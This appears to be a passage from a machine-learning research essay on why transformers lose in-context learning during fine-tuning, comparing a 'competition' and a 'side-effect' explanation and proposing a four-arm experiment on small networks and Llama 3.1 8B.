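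Labels that the model can't memorize give a cleaner test, but only if the prompts also lack useful examples. When the examples are useful, both views predict that ICL will survive. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, worked out how much training supports ICL once a network has memorized the common associations. In their two-layer model, the gradient that reaches the ICL weights shrinks to approximately this fraction of its former size:

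r + (1 − r)·v

Here r is the share of queries about tokens too rare to memorize, and v is the share of the remaining queries whose answer differs from the usual one. If r is 10% and v is 5%, the ICL weights receive 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5% of the gradient they would otherwise get. If r and v are both zero, the ICL weights receive almost no gradient, even when every prompt contains the answer.

The theorem concerns how ICL forms, but the same reasoning should apply to a network that already has it. Once the network memorizes, training could stop maintaining ICL, and later weight changes could then damage it. Both views would then be partly right about the same loss of ICL.

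Musat and colleagues also proved that in long contexts the gradient grows in proportion to the number of times the relevant pair appears. Chan and colleagues found a similar tendency in small networks. With four examples in each prompt, ICL was stronger when more of them were relevant, and it never appeared when only one was. Both views are consistent with these results and with the finding in *Contrast Matters* that mixing related and unrelated examples preserves ICL. Their predictions differ only for what happens after the model has thoroughly memorized the answers.

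### Frozen weights, weight decay and recovery

If fine-tuning harms ICL through the query-key weights, freezing them should protect it. The competition view predicts that conflict scores would still fall, because the model could store answers in its value weights or MLP layers. In Lee and colleagues' linear-attention experiment, the value-tuned model had the lowest error of the fine-tuned models when the examples showed the opposite of the trained task. That favors the side-effect view, but the model had no MLP layers in which to store answers, and their test on a language model did not use contradictory examples. A preserved new-task score would not settle the question, because freezing the query-key weights would also block the first-layer attention change that ended ICL in the two-layer network.

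Weight decay should have opposite effects on ICL in the two settings. Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that, in training from scratch, a moderate penalty on large weights preserved ICL, apparently by making memorization harder. But in zero-shot fine-tuning, weights that serve only ICL receive no gradient to offset the decay, so it would gradually erase them. Applying the decay only to the MLP layers would help separate these effects, because it should delay a loss of ICL caused by memorization but make little difference to one caused by damaged attention.

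Fast recovery of ICL is consistent with both views. Symbol tuning produced most of its improvement within 1,000 to 2,000 steps, whereas the earlier instruction tuning had taken 40,000 steps for the 8-billion-parameter model. Extra training alone doesn't explain the change, since the same number of additional steps of instruction tuning left accuracy on reversed labels at 26.3%, compared with 53.0% after symbol tuning. The fast recovery suggests that much of the machinery for ICL was still there, but memorized answers could have displaced it or a habit could have overridden it.

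The amount of in-context data needed also depends on the test. Accuracy with arbitrary labels changed substantially when symbol tuning made up only 16% of the training mixture, while the ability to follow reversed labels kept improving as the share rose.

### A four-arm experiment

A more decisive experiment would start with a small transformer that can learn in context but has not memorized any labels. Researchers would then continue training copies of it under each of the four combinations of fixed or random labels and useful or missing examples.

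The model could follow the 2025 design of Singh and colleagues, which has two layers, eight attention heads per layer and a width of 64. It would also need MLP layers, because the attention-only version barely learned to recall a label that wasn't in the prompt. Singh and colleagues trained their model on batches of 32 sequences, using the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.00001.

In the first stage, the network would see two labelled characters and a query, with the labels reshuffled for every sequence. Networks trained this way from scratch got stuck, so the researchers could copy the second layer and output weights from a run with fixed labels. They would freeze these weights until in-context learning formed, then train all the weights until accuracy on new tasks had stayed above 95% for two million sequences.

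The second stage would use 1,600 of the characters. In the fixed-label arms, each character would get a new permanent label, so that the borrowed weights contained no correct answers. In the random-label arms, the labels would keep changing. Prompts with useful examples would include a labelled image of the query's class, and the other prompts would have four blank tokens in place of the two labelled images.

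Without the blanks, the query would be the only position to attend to, so the query-key weights would receive no gradient and fine-tuning could not damage them. The blanks should sometimes replace the irrelevant example during the first stage, so that they are already familiar to the model when fine-tuning begins.

With random labels and no examples, the network does best by giving all 1,600 labels equal probability, for a loss of ln 1,600, or about 7.4. The changing labels would also keep pushing the weights in random directions, which might harm ICL by itself. A control could train the network toward equal probabilities, which gives the same average gradient without the noise.

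The learning rate needs a similar check. *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models that make predictions about tables from labelled rows in the prompt. At learning rates of 0.01 or higher, the models lost their ability to learn in context and gave nearly constant predictions. Running all four arms at several lower rates would show whether the data or overly large steps caused any loss of in-context learning.

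Four tests would cover the main possibilities:

- The new-task test uses arbitrary labels for characters left out of the second stage.
- The conflict test swaps the labels of two trained characters.
- The memory test shows a trained character after four blanks.
- The agreement test shows a trained character together with a correctly labelled example.

The experiment should also include the test for context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), because the model in the arm with fixed labels and useful examples may learn to choose between labels in the prompt without being able to recall them unaided.

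In the 2025 study, Singh and colleagues scored only the network's preference between the two labels in the prompt. This would hide format specialization, because a network that always ranked some third answer highest could still get a perfect score. Researchers should score the unrestricted answers as well.

The experimenters would save a copy of the network after 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, up to about two million, by which time each character would have been the query about 42,000 times. They would then train each copy for 1,000 steps on shuffled labels to measure how fast in-context learning returns, and compare this with a network that never had in-context learning. They would repeat the experiment from ten random starting points to see how much the results vary.

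### What each view expects

| Training in the second stage | Competition view | Side-effect view |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels, useful examples | ICL lasts at first, then fades as the network memorizes labels | ICL lasts while training still relies on it |
| Fixed labels, no examples | Conflict scores fall as memory improves, and new-task scores fall later if at all | Both scores fall, possibly before memory improves |
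| Random labels, useful examples | ICL lasts | ICL lasts |
| Random labels, no examples | ICL lasts | ICL fades if missing examples and a new answer habit are enough |

A small network in the arm with fixed labels and useful examples will probably lose ICL eventually, as networks trained from scratch do. This loss would be compatible with the side-effect view, because zero-shot fine-tuning could still erode ICL in a different way. So the arms without examples matter most in the small network.

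One version of the side-effect view, the theory of Lee and colleagues, instead agrees with the competition view that ICL should survive training on random labels without examples. In that theory, the pressure on the query-key weights comes from storing an answer, and random labels leave nothing to store. The agreement test can separate these explanations in the arm with fixed labels and no examples. Adding a correct example should not lower accuracy if memorized answers have merely displaced ICL, but it should if examples now distort the stored answer.

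### Published runs that come close

Several studies cover part of this design, but none appears to combine all four arms. Lee and colleagues' linear-attention experiment is the closest match for fixed labels without examples, and it found that ICL failed even on the trained task.

They also trained all the weights on a mix of prompts with and without examples, which approximates fixed labels with useful examples. Error on the trained task was low, but few-shot error on the opposite task was higher than after tuning only the value weights. Useful examples from one task did not fully protect ICL on another. However, they gradually phased out the few-shot loss, so by the end training no longer rewarded using the examples. Russin and colleagues kept useful examples throughout their grid experiments, but their main tests did not return to new grids afterwards.

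Symbol tuning is similar to the arm with random labels and useful examples. Each prompt used arbitrary labels drawn from about 30,000 symbols and contained two to ten examples per class. Accuracy on new tasks with arbitrary labels and no instructions rose by 5.5 to 11.1 points, depending on the model.

The same paper includes a control that resembles random labels without examples. The researchers gave every example its own random symbol, so the prompts contained no pattern and the model had nothing to memorize. After tuning, accuracy on new tasks fell when the labels were meaningful, and fell or stayed the same when they were arbitrary. This gives the side-effect view some support, but prompts full of meaningless examples might teach a model to ignore examples, which prompts without examples would not do.

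### Reading a mixed result

Suppose the small network starts with a new-task accuracy of 95%, where chance is 50%. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Training in the second stage | New-task accuracy after 1,000 steps | New-task accuracy after 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels, useful examples | 95% | 80% |
| Fixed labels, no examples | 85% | 70% |
| Random labels, useful examples | 95% | 95% |
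| Random labels, no examples | 85% | 85% |

Suppose also that in the arm with fixed labels and no examples, accuracy on the memory test is 3% after 1,000 steps and 97% after a million. The early loss of 10 points can't come from memorization, because it is the same with random labels and the network has memorized almost nothing by then. The later loss of 15 points occurs only with fixed labels, even when the examples are useful, so memorization is the likely cause. Both processes would have acted, one after the other, but we couldn't tell this from the final score of 70% alone.

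If accuracy with fixed labels and no examples had instead fallen to 60%, the combined loss would have been larger than the sum of the separate losses. That would mean memorization does more damage when training no longer supports ICL. This comparison is not very informative when accuracy is near 50%, because accuracy can hardly fall further.

Suppose instead that the score fell to 60% in the arm with fixed labels and no examples but stayed at 95% in the other three. Either competition or the mechanism of Lee and colleagues could explain this. If the network recalled 97% of the labels on the memory test, a score of 98% on the agreement test would favor competition, while 60% would mean that examples were interfering with what it had memorized.

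### Repeating the experiment on a language model

The pretrained model could be the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, since instruction tuning might already have changed how a model uses its prompt. The data could be 1,000 invented names, each paired with a well-known city to avoid the garbled copying that complicated the Gemini Nano experiment.

In the arms with useful examples, the prompt would state where six people live, including the person in the question. In the other arms, it would contain only the question. Depending on the arm, each name would keep the same city or get a new one every time. The researchers would test the model after it had seen each name 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 times, which takes a million prompts. A fifth copy of the model, trained for as long on ordinary text, would show how much ICL changes without any of these tasks.

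The new-task tests should range from unfamiliar names to film reviews labelled "foo" and "bar". If a gate causes the loss, the loss should be greatest for questions that resemble the training data. If the model starts answering film reviews with the names of cities, it has picked up a habit. Comparing only the probabilities of "foo" and "bar" would then show whether the model can still learn from the examples which label goes with which kind of review.

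The arm with fixed cities and useful examples is the most important, because it is not yet known whether a pretrained model loses ICL under those conditions. A loss that appeared only after hundreds of repetitions, and only with fixed cities, would be strong evidence that the transience seen in small networks also occurs in fine-tuning. If ICL survived all 1,000 repetitions in this arm but fell within the first ten in both arms without examples, competition could not explain the early loss, though competition might still appear in longer runs.
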